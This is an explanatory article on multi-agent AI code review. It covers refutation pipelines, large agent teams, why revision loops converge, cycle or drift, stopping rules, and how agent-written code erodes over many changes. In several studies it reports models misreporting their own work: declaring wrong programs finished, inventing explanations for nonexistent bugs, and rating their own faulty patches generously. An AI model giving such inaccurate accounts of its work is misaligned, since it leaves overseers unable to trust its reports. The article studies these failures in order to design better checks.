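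*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) filtered reports of faults in widely used software, mostly security flaws, by trying to refute them. One agent argued that a suspected fault was real while two others tried to disprove it. The two saw the claim but not the first agent's reasoning, so that its argument wouldn't influence them. Suspected faults that survived went to a larger group, then to a practical test and a model from another company. Over 31 days, the process rejected about 79% of roughly 171 candidates. Some of the rest became officially recorded vulnerabilities.

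Agreement among the agents was a poor guide to whether a flaw was real. In an early round, ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, believing that its responses would reveal to an attacker whether a guess was partly right. Another agent ran the code and found that the responses were identical, so the flaw didn't exist. In another case, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because they thought an attacker would need a 174-megabyte file to trigger it. Agarwal had another agent look for a smaller file, and it found a way to trigger the flaw with 4.8 kilobytes.

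Using a different model as a reviewer helped in one project, where Codex found errors in three of 19 repairs that Claude agents had approved. But Agarwal didn't test the parts of the method separately or measure how many real faults it rejected. An agent that has to disprove findings will probably reject more real faults as well as more false alarms, so refutation makes most sense when a false alarm takes a lot of work to check, as when a volunteer has to investigate each report.

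### Large teams with shared records

A large team of agents can divide up a whole codebase and track the work in shared records, such as a forum or a database. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng, Najt and colleagues, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents used a database to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a team of 45 agents that searched 15 open-source projects for vulnerabilities. Each agent had the same instructions and its own virtual computer. The agents posted what they found on a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent, the arbiter, decided whether each vulnerability was real and new.

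The team found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Agents running the same model but working alone found 21 using 6.5 million. But Anthropic had told the solo agents to search only the core of each project, and about half of the team's finds were outside it. Within the core, the two methods found about as many vulnerabilities per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so a company that could afford both methods would find more than it would with either alone. The comparison doesn't show how much the agents' reviews of one another contributed.

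Large teams have more trouble when their members depend on one another's work. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin) describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had hundreds of agents build a web browser. At first, the agents had equal roles and used a shared file to choose tasks. They kept locking one another out of the file, and 20 agents did only as much work as one to three would have. They also avoided difficult tasks. In the final design, planners divide the work among workers. Each worker sees only its own task, edits its own copy of the code, and sends the planner a report that includes any concerns.

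### Cost, delay and weaknesses

| Arrangement | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | One extra session per review | One review | Nobody else looks for what it misses |
| Specialists and a coordinator | $1.19 on average at Cloudflare, $15 to $25 at Anthropic | About 4 minutes at Cloudflare, 20 at Anthropic | The coordinator can drop or downgrade a real fault |
| Refutation | Several sessions for each suspected fault | Each reply has to wait for the one before | Agents can talk one another out of a real fault |
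| Large team | About 100,000 tokens per vulnerability in Anthropic's experiment | Hours or days | Agents get in one another's way or repeat the same mistake |

Specialists work at the same time, so adding one increases the review's cost more than its duration. Refutation takes longer because the agents have to answer one another in turn.

Anthropic's reviews cost at least 12 times as much as Cloudflare's. Anthropic says it designed its system for depth rather than speed, and the system checks suspected bugs before reporting them. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is the price customers pay, while Cloudflare's is an internal cost that leaves out one model Cloudflare runs on its own service. Nobody has tested both systems on the same faults, so it isn't clear what the extra money buys.

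### A small group or a large team

A well-instructed single agent can match a team of specialists. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared a system of 18 specialists with one agent that received all 18 sets of instructions in a single prompt. Both reviewed 328 changes to Java code. Model judges rated 56% of the single agent's reviews fully accurate, compared with 49% of the team's. The single agent used 1,610 tokens per review and the team used 47,222. In a second comparison, where the agents had tools, 75% of the team's reviews were fully accurate, compared with 64% of the single agent's. But only 80% of the team's reviews asked for a concrete improvement, compared with 98% of the single agent's.

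These agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the figures may not apply to current models. They still raise the possibility that Cloudflare's system gained more from careful instructions than from the division into specialists, since Cloudflare replaced a hasty prompt with several careful ones.

Some evidence also supports having one agent see all the findings and give the verdict. Anthropic had groups of four agents make decisions such as whom to hire. The facts they shared favored the wrong choice, but each agent also had facts that only it knew, which pointed to the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A group of reviewers may similarly disregard a fault that only one of them has noticed.

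Large teams are easiest to justify when there is a lot to search. For example, a security audit of 15 projects can keep dozens of agents busy in a way that a 60-line pull request can't. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley found that teams beat single agents on some tasks even when the single agents had plenty of time. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents were ahead after two hours, but teams of ten or 30 caught up when they had longer.

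A large team can still have one agent decide on each finding, as Anthropic's did, but sending every change through the same agent is more of a problem. Cursor tried this with an integrator that checked and combined the work of hundreds of agents. The integrator became a bottleneck, so Cursor removed it and accepted a small, steady rate of errors. The system later saved up to 1,000 changes an hour, whereas a single reviewer working at Cloudflare's median speed would get through about 16.

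Cloudflare, which averaged about 180 reviews an hour, avoids the bottleneck by starting a new coordinator for each review. But a coordinator that sees only one pull request can't tell whether that request conflicts with another under review at the same time. Cursor had wanted its integrator to have the overall view that such a coordinator lacks.

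## Why repeated review settles, runs in circles or never ends

In OpenAI's experiment, agents revised each change until every agent reviewer approved it. Some reviewers may keep objecting forever, and others may approve a change that is wrong. We can see when each happens by treating a round of review and revision as a rule that turns one draft into the next, and applying that rule repeatedly.

### Fixed points, cycles and drift

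Suppose a writer submits this function, which calculates the average price of the products on a web page:

```python
def average(prices):
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

A reviewer reports that the function crashes when the list is empty, so the writer adds two lines:

```python
def average(prices):
    if not prices:
        return 0
    return sum(prices) / len(prices)
```

If the reviewer now finds nothing, every later round returns the same function. A draft that a round leaves unchanged is a fixed point, and a loop that reaches one has converged. Convergence means only that this reviewer and this writer have nothing more to change, so the function may still be wrong. Here, a page with no products will show customers an average price of 0 instead of a message that there are no products.

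The loop could instead enter a cycle, in which it keeps returning to the same drafts in the same order. Suppose the next reviewer, who has no record of earlier rounds, objects that `return 0` hides missing data. The writer replaces that line:

```python
        raise ValueError("no prices")
```

Another reviewer then objects that this error will crash the page and recommends returning 0. The review is back where it was two rounds ago, although each objection was reasonable.

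In drift, every round produces a draft that hasn't appeared before. Over three rounds, the writer could replace `return 0` with each of these lines in turn:

```python
        return default
        return settings["empty_average"]
        return settings["empty_average"][country]
```

One reviewer recommended letting the caller choose the value, another recommended a company-wide setting, and a third recommended a setting for each country. Such drift can improve code for a while, but nothing in the review loop stops it.

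Drift can't last forever if the model always gives the same response to the same draft, sees only that draft, and can't exceed a maximum length. The number of possible drafts is then finite, so the loop must eventually return to an earlier draft and repeat from there. This may take very many rounds, and real loops rarely meet all three conditions. Models usually choose their words partly at random, agents may see earlier findings, and code can keep growing.

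### Repeating the repair and damage rates

A loop's effect on correctness depends on the repair rate α and the damage rate β, which together set the break-even accuracy, α ÷ (α + β). If *p*ₙ is the share that is correct after *n* rounds and both rates stay constant, then

*p*ₙ₊₁ = *p*ₙ + α(1 − *p*ₙ) − β*p*ₙ

The share stops changing when each round repairs as many drafts as it damages, which happens exactly at the break-even accuracy. Call this level *L*. Subtracting *L* from both sides and repeating the step *n* times gives

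*p*ₙ − *L* = (1 − α − β)ⁿ × (*p*₀ − *L*)

So each round multiplies the gap between the current share and *L* by 1 − α − β. The share ends up at the same value wherever it starts, though the starting share affects how far it has to move. Individual drafts can keep changing after the share settles, as long as repairs and damage balance.

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates for small models that repeatedly looked for bugs and fixed them. In one setting, α was 0.062 and β was 0.293. These rates give a final level of 17.5%, and the gap shrinks to 64.5% of its size each round. Applied to a set of programs that are all correct at the start, they have this effect:

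| Rounds | Share of programs still correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 18% |
| No limit | 17.5% |

The first round breaks 293 of 1,000 correct programs. The second breaks 207 of the 707 that are still correct and repairs only 18 of the 293 broken ones.

Constant rates are a simplification, partly because some faults are harder to repair than others. *Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it revise faulty Python functions three times, whether or not it had already fixed them. In one version of the experiment, the model saw an up-to-date test report before each revision. Of 150 runs, 123 had a correct program after the first revision. The study's percentages imply that the second revision repaired only four of the other 27 programs and broke 26 of the 123, leaving 101 correct. The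 repair rate fell from 82% to 15%, presumably because the first revision fixed the easy faults. After the third revision, 104 programs were correct, although 128 had been correct at some point.

The formula also leaves out fixed points. If a reviewer finds nothing wrong with a correct program and would respond the same way every time, the program will stay correct, but the formula still gives it a 29.3% chance of breaking in every later round. The 17.5% figure, which is extrapolated from average rates, therefore probably overstates the eventual damage.

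### Fixing programs that have no bugs

Wang-Lin and colleagues took 20 programming contest problems and, for each, 40 C++ programs that people had submitted, some correct and some not. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the hidden tests within the time limit. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B then tried to fix the programs over repeated rounds. In each round, the models received only the current program and instructions stating that it might or might not contain bugs. They had no record of earlier rounds, no test results and no description of the problem.

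In some runs, the model rewrote the whole file. In others, it named the most important bug and supplied a single edit, given as a passage to find and its replacement. The table shows Gemini's rates at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next word or word fragment. The last column is the level the formula gives for those rates.

| Method | Programs at the start | Repair rate α | Damage rate β | Level if rates are constant |
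|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single edits | Correct | 6.2% | 29.3% | 17.5% |
| Single edits | Incorrect | 2.3% | 26.1% | 8% |
| Whole file | Correct | 4.0% | 16.5% | 20% |
| Whole file | Incorrect | 10.1% | 7.3% | 58% |

Programs that started out correct have a repair rate because the model sometimes repaired what it had broken. If the rates were constant, both rows for each method would show the same final level, whichever programs the loop started with. With whole-file edits the levels are 20% and 58%, so a single pair of rates can't describe every program.

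Single edits did more damage than whole-file rewrites and led to more and longer cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep its logic consistent, while a model limited to one edit may need another edit to compensate for the last. They also suspect that a model can often produce only one correct version of a given program. It writes that version if it can rewrite everything, but otherwise treats the existing code's differences from that version as bugs.

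In one of Gemini's cycles, the program calculated the length of a domain name as `l - k` in one round and `l - k + 1` in the next. Each time, Gemini generated an explanation of why the existing formula miscounted the characters. Some two-step cycles like this alternated between a correct and an incorrect program, so whether the final code worked depended on whether the round limit was odd or even.

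Some loops reached a fixed point only because the model malfunctioned. It reported a bug, then replaced a passage with an identical one or tried to replace code that wasn't in the program. The program stayed the same, so the loop ended, even though the model hadn't judged the program correct. A system that checks only whether the draft has changed would count these loops as successes.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also searched Qwen's internal activity for the source of its tendency to edit. They averaged the activity on programs the model classified with high confidence as buggy, and subtracted the average for programs it classified with high confidence as bug-free. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state that they could add or subtract while it ran. Subtracting it stopped the edits, which preserved every correct program and repaired no incorrect ones. Adding it made the model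 report more bugs. Given a correct program that prints "Hello, World!", the model called it correct and reported a bug in the same passage. With the direction subtracted, the model accepted a program that prints "Hello, Word!" instead.

The direction controls how readily the model finds bugs, real or invented. If a team weakened it, review loops would converge sooner but would also miss real bugs.

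### What carries over to stronger models

These damage rates are probably much higher than a current model's would be. Both models are small and old, and they had to infer what each program was for, which a pull request reviewer can usually read in the description. Claude Opus 4.7 damaged 3% of its own correct contest programs and repaired as many as it broke. But newer models can still do harm, as Codex did when it reviewed Claude's programs.

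Experiments in repeated rewriting show how newer models behave over many rounds, though most measure change rather than correctness. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 improve the abstracts of 50 machine-learning papers ten times each without altering their content. At temperature 0, every abstract eventually came back from a round unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. At the default setting, which allows more randomness, 94% did, after 4.7 rounds on average. A Gemini model picked the final version for all ten of the abstracts it judged.

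A draft left unchanged in one round was sometimes changed in a later one. In the last round at the default setting, GPT-5.5 left only 56% of the abstracts unchanged. Even at temperature 0, it changed 8% of them, so it didn't always give the same response to the same draft.

Code also tends to settle, but more slowly. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, asked GPT-5.1 to make 230 Java files more readable, five times in a row. The files came from a teaching collection and were already well written, yet GPT-5.1 left only 45% of the lines unchanged in the first round, compared with 92% in the fifth. When they removed the comments or replaced the names with meaningless ones, the rewritten files still ended up with a similar structure, which suggests that the model was moving the code toward its default style.

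The result depended on the instructions. When instructed specifically to improve names, GPT-5.1 was still renaming things in about a fifth of the lines in the later rounds. Peitek and colleagues point out that the prompt included no criterion for when a name was good enough.

Instructions that demand a change can prevent repeated review from settling. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that older models such as GPT-4o, when made to paraphrase sentences 15 times in a row, soon began to alternate between two similar sets of wordings. Each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The pattern persisted when the researchers varied the prompt or rotated among four models, so switching models does not reliably break a cycle.

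In *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), the researchers had models repeatedly vary small programs that control a simulated agent on a grid. Each run had 300 steps, and the researchers accepted every valid change. The models kept returning to a few forms. In 87% of the runs, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. Conventional random changes didn't have this effect.

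A review prompt that tells the model to find problems may have a similar effect, because the reviewer has to object to something. A better model might still say it found nothing, but it can't satisfy contradictory requirements. In *I Let Agents Write My Code*, the developer Dmitry Bondarchuk describes a loop in which Codex wrote code and other agents reviewed it. One part of his specification described what the software should do, and another described a design that put a piece of logic in a different place. Codex followed the first part, and a reviewer objected that the change violated the design. Codex then followed the design, and the reviewer objected that the required behavior was missing. Bondarchuk watched four rounds before he realized the specification was at fault.

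### Agreement on the fault but not on the remedy

Reviewers can cause the same problem even when the specification doesn't contradict itself. Contrast Security's *When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree* describes a run in which agents changed how users update their email addresses. Users now had to enter a password and then confirm the change through a message to the old address. The writer built this correctly but left in place an older function that let users edit any part of their account directly, so they could still update their email address without confirming the change.

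The security reviewer caught this in the first round and made it a blocking finding. The writer then made the old function reject any request that included an email address. But existing programs routinely sent the whole user record, including the email address, even when updating something else, so their requests began to fail. In the second round the writer repaired those failures, and four reviewers reported that the confirmation step could again be avoided. There were now seven blocking findings. The third round didn't resolve the problem, and the loop stopped at its limit after about half an hour, with 37 findings open, seven of them blocking.

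Contrast Security blames the wording of the findings. One reviewer told the writer to "reject" email changes that came through the old function, another to "strip" the address from the request, and a third to "ignore" it. The writer received these as separate findings and couldn't satisfy all of them at once.

The remedies differ less than that account suggests, because whether the address is stripped or ignored, the user's request succeeds and the address stays the same. Only rejection conflicts with them, and the first round had already shown that rejection breaks existing programs. An agent that knew this could have merged the findings into one instruction to accept the request and leave the address unchanged. The rise from one blocking finding to seven may also make the code look worse than it was, because four reviewers were reporting the same flaw.

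This was one run by a security company, which says most of its runs converge. It didn't repeat the run with consistent wording, so we can't tell whether the wording was the cause. A second difficulty, according to the company, was that the repair required two functions to work together while the writer revised one file at a time.

### When to stop

Most loops limit the number of rounds, which guarantees that they end and caps the cost, but reaching the limit doesn't show whether the work is good. Contrast Security warns that a loop that runs out of rounds can look exactly like one that converged. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) therefore recommends naming each possible ending and never counting an error as a success. The record for the email change, for instance, should read "out of rounds, seven blocking findings" rather than "review complete".

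#### Waiting for a clean round

Many teams would rather stop when the reviewers find nothing, but a reviewer that often raises false alarms will rarely produce a clean round, even when the work is sound. If the chance that it finds nothing wrong with sound work is *q*, and each round is independent, the average wait is 1/*q* rounds for one clean round and (1 + *q*)/*q*² for two in a row. A reviewer that raises a false alarm in 10% of rounds has average waits of about 1.1 and 2.3 rounds. At 80%, the waits are 5 and 30 rounds, and the writer may damage the work each time they act on a false alarm.

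In Bondarchuk's setup, an agent sent work back for any comment, even one about a blank line. One task took four passes of eight to ten minutes each, and the final version differed from the first only in a blank line and a variable name. He changed the rule so that only serious findings sent work back, and his tasks needed fewer rounds.

A clean round can also come too early. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, Calboreanu (2026) had Claude agents check 7,152 lines of instructions for a system of seven agents, and fixed what they found after each round. The nine rounds produced 15, 8, 12, 2, 8, 1, 4, 1 and 0 findings. The number rose three times, partly because the reviewers' task expanded from reading one file at a time to reading all eight together from the sixth round on. Fixing one inconsistency may also have exposed others.

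All five faults that Calboreanu rated serious were mismatches between files, and none appeared before the fourth round. In one, an agent produced a value called `priority_score` while the next agent expected `fix_priority`. If the audit had stopped after the first round with no serious findings, it would have ended after round one and missed all five.

Calboreanu stopped after one clean round but recommends requiring two. A second round helps only if the reviewer might catch a fault it missed in the first. In a separate test with five planted faults, Claude missed a mismatch between files in one of three runs. If its misses are random and occur at that rate, the chance of missing such a fault twice in a row is one in nine. Grok, xAI's model, missed a different fault in all three runs, so a second clean round from Grok would probably have added nothing.

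A reviewer's approval is even weaker evidence when it is reviewing its own work. Gao and colleagues replayed 900 runs to see what would happen if each stopped when the model declared its program finished. The model declared nearly all the programs finished, and 29.5% of those were wrong. When programs also had to pass the tests available to the model, only 2.4% of the accepted ones were wrong.

#### Watching how much the draft changes

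Another approach, which Wu and colleagues suggest, is to stop once the edits stay small for several rounds. They counted an abstract as settled when two rounds in a row changed less than 2% of the characters and barely altered its length. This check takes little work because it doesn't need a reviewer's opinion.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) compared several stopping rules on 60 questions that required combining facts from different passages. One agent wrote an answer and another criticized it, for up to six rounds. Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once and applied every rule to the same drafts, so the differences come from the rules alone. A model scored each draft's quality from 0 to 1.

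| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always run six rounds | 6.0 | | 0.670 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | No change | 0.670 |
| Stop when the meaning barely changes for two rounds | 3.9 | 38% fewer | 0.666 |
| Always run three rounds | 3.0 | 53% fewer | 0.671 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | 86% fewer | 0.700 |
| Also stop when a judge sees no improvement | 2.4 | 129% more | 0.666 |

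Stopping the loop when a revision barely changed the draft's meaning saved over a third of the cost with no clear loss of quality. But a limit of three rounds saved more, and the first draft scored highest, though its lead over the sixth draft could be due to chance. Waiting for the critic's approval saved nothing, because the loop still averaged six rounds. Asking a judge to score every draft ended the loop sooner, but the scoring cost more than the skipped rounds would have.

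Choosing each question's highest-scoring draft afterward would have raised the average to 0.785. Shrivastava concludes that a much better draft usually exists and that none of the rules can find it. Part of that increase probably comes from randomness in the scores, since the highest score among six equally good drafts would still be above average. The answers were also short and came from a small model, so the study provides little evidence about long documents or code, where revision has more to improve.

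In an earlier version of the project, Shrivastava claimed to have proved that such loops approach a single fixed point, but withdrew the claim because nobody has shown that a language model meets the proof's conditions. The remaining proof, that the loop ends, follows from the six-round limit. The changes got smaller on average, but they shrank in every round for only about 5% of questions.

Small edits can also make a review look settled when it isn't. The cycle between `l - k` and `l - k + 1` altered only a few characters of a program, so a 2% threshold would have stopped it at once, perhaps on the wrong version. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system in which agents review and revise proposals for telescope time, the writer sometimes answered criticism with trivial edits while the reviewer repeated the same comments. The system therefore stops only when both the text and the reviewer's score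 have stopped changing.

Comparing each draft only with the previous one misses cycles that involve large changes. If a writer restructures a file and then restores it, both steps look like progress. For this reason, Peitek and colleagues compared each version with all the earlier ones. A program can detect exact repetitions with very little computation by storing a short fingerprint of every draft and looking for a match.

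#### Counting blocking findings and handing over to a person

Contrast Security recommends escalating the work to a person whenever the number of blocking findings doesn't fall from one round to the next. In its own run, this rule would have brought in a person when the count rose from one to seven. A finding that appears in two consecutive rounds is another warning sign.

This rule will sometimes interrupt a loop that is working. If Calboreanu had applied it to all findings, it would have stopped the audit in the third round, when the count rose from eight to 12 because the reviewers had begun to look for more kinds of fault. The interruption would have taken some of a person's time, but letting the email loop run on achieved nothing. The rule works only if duplicates are merged first, since otherwise the count can rise just because more reviewers notice the same fault.

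Agents can also get stuck within a round, for example by repeatedly running the same failing command. The system in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) keeps a fingerprint of each action and detects repetition within three attempts. It first warns the agent, then pauses and asks the user what to do if the agent repeats the action again.

The last draft may not be the best one, whichever rule ends the loop. Gao and colleagues tested a system that kept the latest program to pass a set of tests and discarded revisions that failed them. Ordinary revision broke 13 of 135 correct programs, while the system broke none. But the system repaired 93 of 135 incorrect programs, compared with 100 for ordinary revision, possibly because some repairs take several steps and the system discarded the intermediate versions.

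### Memory and a fixed standard

Agents with no record of earlier rounds can't detect a cycle, because they treat each draft as new. Giving them that record can break the cycle, since the same draft may then lead to a different response. The most useful entries give the reason someone abandoned an approach. In Contrast Security's run, a one-line note that rejecting the requests broke existing programs might have stopped a reviewer from asking for rejection again.

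Bondarchuk added an agent that runs after each round, reads all the earlier findings and changes, and decides whether the loop is making progress. In his example, it reported that the reviewer was alternating between two objections and that two sections of the specification probably conflicted. He corrected the specification in two minutes, and the next attempt succeeded.

In Qiu and Gill's arrangement, the writer also keeps a log of how the work has changed. The reviewer and critic agree on one review before the writer edits anything. In Contrast Security's run, this might have given the writer one remedy instead of three. But discussion can also make a review worse. In one case the reviewer reported a real bug and a few tentative concerns, and the critic endorsed them all and added a speculative one. The model that scored the review judged three of its five comments unfounded.

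A record can do harm if it describes an old version of the work. Gao and colleagues gave models a correct program together with a test report from an earlier, faulty version, without saying that the report was out of date. One program was supposed to shift letters by four places in the alphabet, but the earlier version shifted them by 12. The old report led a smaller model to change the four back to 12 in all five attempts. A larger model broke 34 of 135 correct programs after reading old reports, compared with four after reading current ones. Each finding in the record should therefore include the version it applies to, and a reviewer should check whether it still holds before the writer acts on it.

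Memory can also make a reviewer lenient. The tianpan.co blog post *The Verifier Loop That Couldn't Converge* argues that a reviewer who sees a long history of revisions may reward the effort even when the work hasn't improved. It suggests showing accepted work to a second reviewer who hasn't seen the history. If that reviewer rejects it, the loop may have produced only agreement between two agents. Khullar and colleagues similarly found that models rate their own faulty patches more generously in the conversation that produced them. A team can get the benefits of both memory and a fresh review by giving the writer the full history and the final reviewer only the requirements and the decisions already made.

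Without a fixed standard, one reviewer may block a change for a missing comment and the next may block it for having too many, leaving the writer with no stable target. Calboreanu recommends settling the checklist and the set of files before the first round, so that a falling number of findings reflects fewer faults rather than a change in what reviewers checked. A written definition of "blocking" likewise keeps severity judgments consistent between rounds.

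Keeping the same standard doesn't make a model apply it consistently or show that the standard is right. Bondarchuk's specification didn't change during his four rounds, but the loop went in circles because the specification contradicted itself.

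## How quality declines and output swells over many rounds

Each review loop improves a single change, so the codebase as a whole can get worse even if every change is correct and readable. Agents tend to copy what is already there and add code more readily than they remove it, and their reviewers usually judge each change alone.

### Ten changes that each pass review

Suppose an online shop stores every amount in the smallest unit of its currency, so it records $5.00 as 500. An agent has to show prices on invoices and writes this function:

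```python
def format_price(amount, currency):
    return f"{amount / 100:.2f} {currency}"
```

Other agents then work on other parts of the shop.

| Change | What the agent did | Versions of the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote `format_price` for invoices | 1 |
| 2 | Wrote `price_text` for order emails | 2 |
| 3 | Copied the invoice code to make a refund page | 3 |
| 4 | Wrote `fmt_amount` for the sales report | 4 |
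| 5 | Reused `price_text` for delivery emails | 4 |
| 6 | Copied the email code to make receipts | 5 |
| 7 | Copied the sales report to make a tax report | 6 |
| 8 | Put the calculation directly into a discount page | 7 |
| 9 | Reused `format_price` for credit notes | 7 |
| 10 | Corrected `format_price` so that invoices can show yen | 7 |

The original function divides amounts by 100 even though the yen has no smaller unit, so it shows 500 yen as 5.00 JPY. Change 10 corrects this on invoices and credit notes, but the other six versions still show yen prices at a hundredth of their real value.

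Every price displayed correctly after each of the first nine changes, and the tenth change matched its description. A reviewer reading only the diffs would have had no reason to object to any of them. A reviewer that searched the repository might have noticed the duplicate at change 2, but would probably have rated it a warning at most. Under Cloudflare's rules, a single warning doesn't block a change.

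If the agent had reused the function at change 2 and others had done the same, change 10 would have corrected every price at once. Instead, someone has to find and edit six more places. The next agent that looks for an example to copy is more likely to find one of the six faulty versions than the corrected one.

### SlopCodeBench

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of decline in *SlopCodeBench*. They wrote 36 programming problems and divided each into three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages, called checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, an agent writes a small program. At each later checkpoint, it gets a new requirement and its own earlier code, but not the conversation that produced that code. The agent chooses the design and never sees the tests. One problem begins with a tool for searching Python files and ends with support for six languages, so an agent that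 builds the first version around Python has a lot to rewrite.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already too complicated. Each function gets a weight:

weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, so every extra "if" raises it. A function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines, and erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines and complexity 20, and ten functions of 25 lines and complexity 2. The large function weighs 200 and the small ones weigh 10 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 300, or 0.67. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

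Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It started with a standard library for reading the user's options, but by the end, hand-written code handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

The researchers also measured 473 Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks.

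| | Agents' code | The 473 repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code was 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the code in the human repositories. Verbosity also rose in most of those repositories, but Orlanski and colleagues report that it grew more than six times as fast per step in the agents' code. These steps aren't equivalent, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while a step in a repository's history is the gap between two randomly chosen versions of a program that may be very large. The agents also worked without a reviewer, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the decline review would prevent.

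It's less clear how much harm the decline in quality does. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of first checkpoints but only 35.5% of last ones, and the cost per checkpoint rose to 2.2 times its starting level, though this may simply be because later requirements are harder. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.02) and a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The program's length predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. The amount of code may therefore hinder agents more than the way it is organized.

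A prompt that told the agent to avoid oversized functions, needless checks and variables used only once helped at the start. With this prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the human repositories, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. But it fully solved only 18 checkpoints instead of 29. Of the three models tested with the prompt, only GPT-5.4 wrote code that improved during a run.

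The prompt's wording may partly explain the decline, because after the first checkpoint it told the agent to focus only on adding the new features, which discourages reorganizing old code. But quality still declined with a second prompt that had the agent plan first and improve the code's structure at the end.

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models. The table shows each at the highest effort setting listed for it.

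| Code | Checkpoints fully solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Human repositories | | 0.34 | 0.19 |

Verbosity has clearly fallen, and GPT-6 Astra's code is less verbose than the average human repository. Erosion has fallen for Claude but not for OpenAI's models, and it depends heavily on the effort setting. GPT-6 Astra's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort. These figures are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code still gets worse from one checkpoint to the next.

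### Cleaning up at OpenAI

The OpenAI team whose agents wrote an entire product ran into the same problem. Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including poor ones. The engineers spent their Fridays, a fifth of their working week, cleaning up, and Lopopolo writes that this didn't scale.

The team replaced the Fridays with written rules, which it calls golden principles, and agents that enforce them. Under one rule, agents should prefer shared helper functions to new ones. That rule would have applied to the shop's prices from change 2 on. Another rule requires agents to check the form of incoming data, or use a library that guarantees it, rather than guess it. At regular intervals, background agents look for code that breaks the rules, update a quality grade for each part of the product, and open small pull requests to fix the code. A person can review most of these pull requests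 in under a minute, and they then merge automatically.

OpenAI's clean-up agents go further than the prompts in SlopCodeBench, which influenced an agent only while it was adding a feature. They return to old code solely to improve it. Lopopolo compares poor code to a high-interest loan, best repaid continuously in small amounts.

But he doesn't report any measure of the code's quality before and after the change, so the evidence that it works is the team's own judgment. The product was also only five months old when he wrote. To find out whether the method keeps working, a team could track how much work it takes an agent to add a feature of similar size each month, and whether the clean-up agents find more to repair over time.

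### Reports that someone has to handle

AI reviewers also generate a lot of output. Cloudflare's AI reviewers reported roughly 157,000 findings in a month, including repeats. Those findings at least go to people already working on the code, while reports from outside a project arrive whether or not anyone there has time for them.

curl, a tool for transferring data, has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer describes the reports it gets in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Early AI reports cited functions that didn't exist and crashes that never happened, and in February 2026 the project stopped paying for reports of security flaws. Then the reports improved, and people sent more of them. Each takes hours or days to assess, and the good ones take longer because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. Several people often run the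 same tools and report the same flaw.

By late October curl was getting about ten reports a day, according to *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026). If each took half a working day, they would occupy five people full-time. Contributors were also submitting more AI-assisted pull requests, many with long generated explanations that Stenberg suspects some contributors didn't understand. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) he rejects the advice to disregard AI reports, because they are "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy", and some describe real vulnerabilities.

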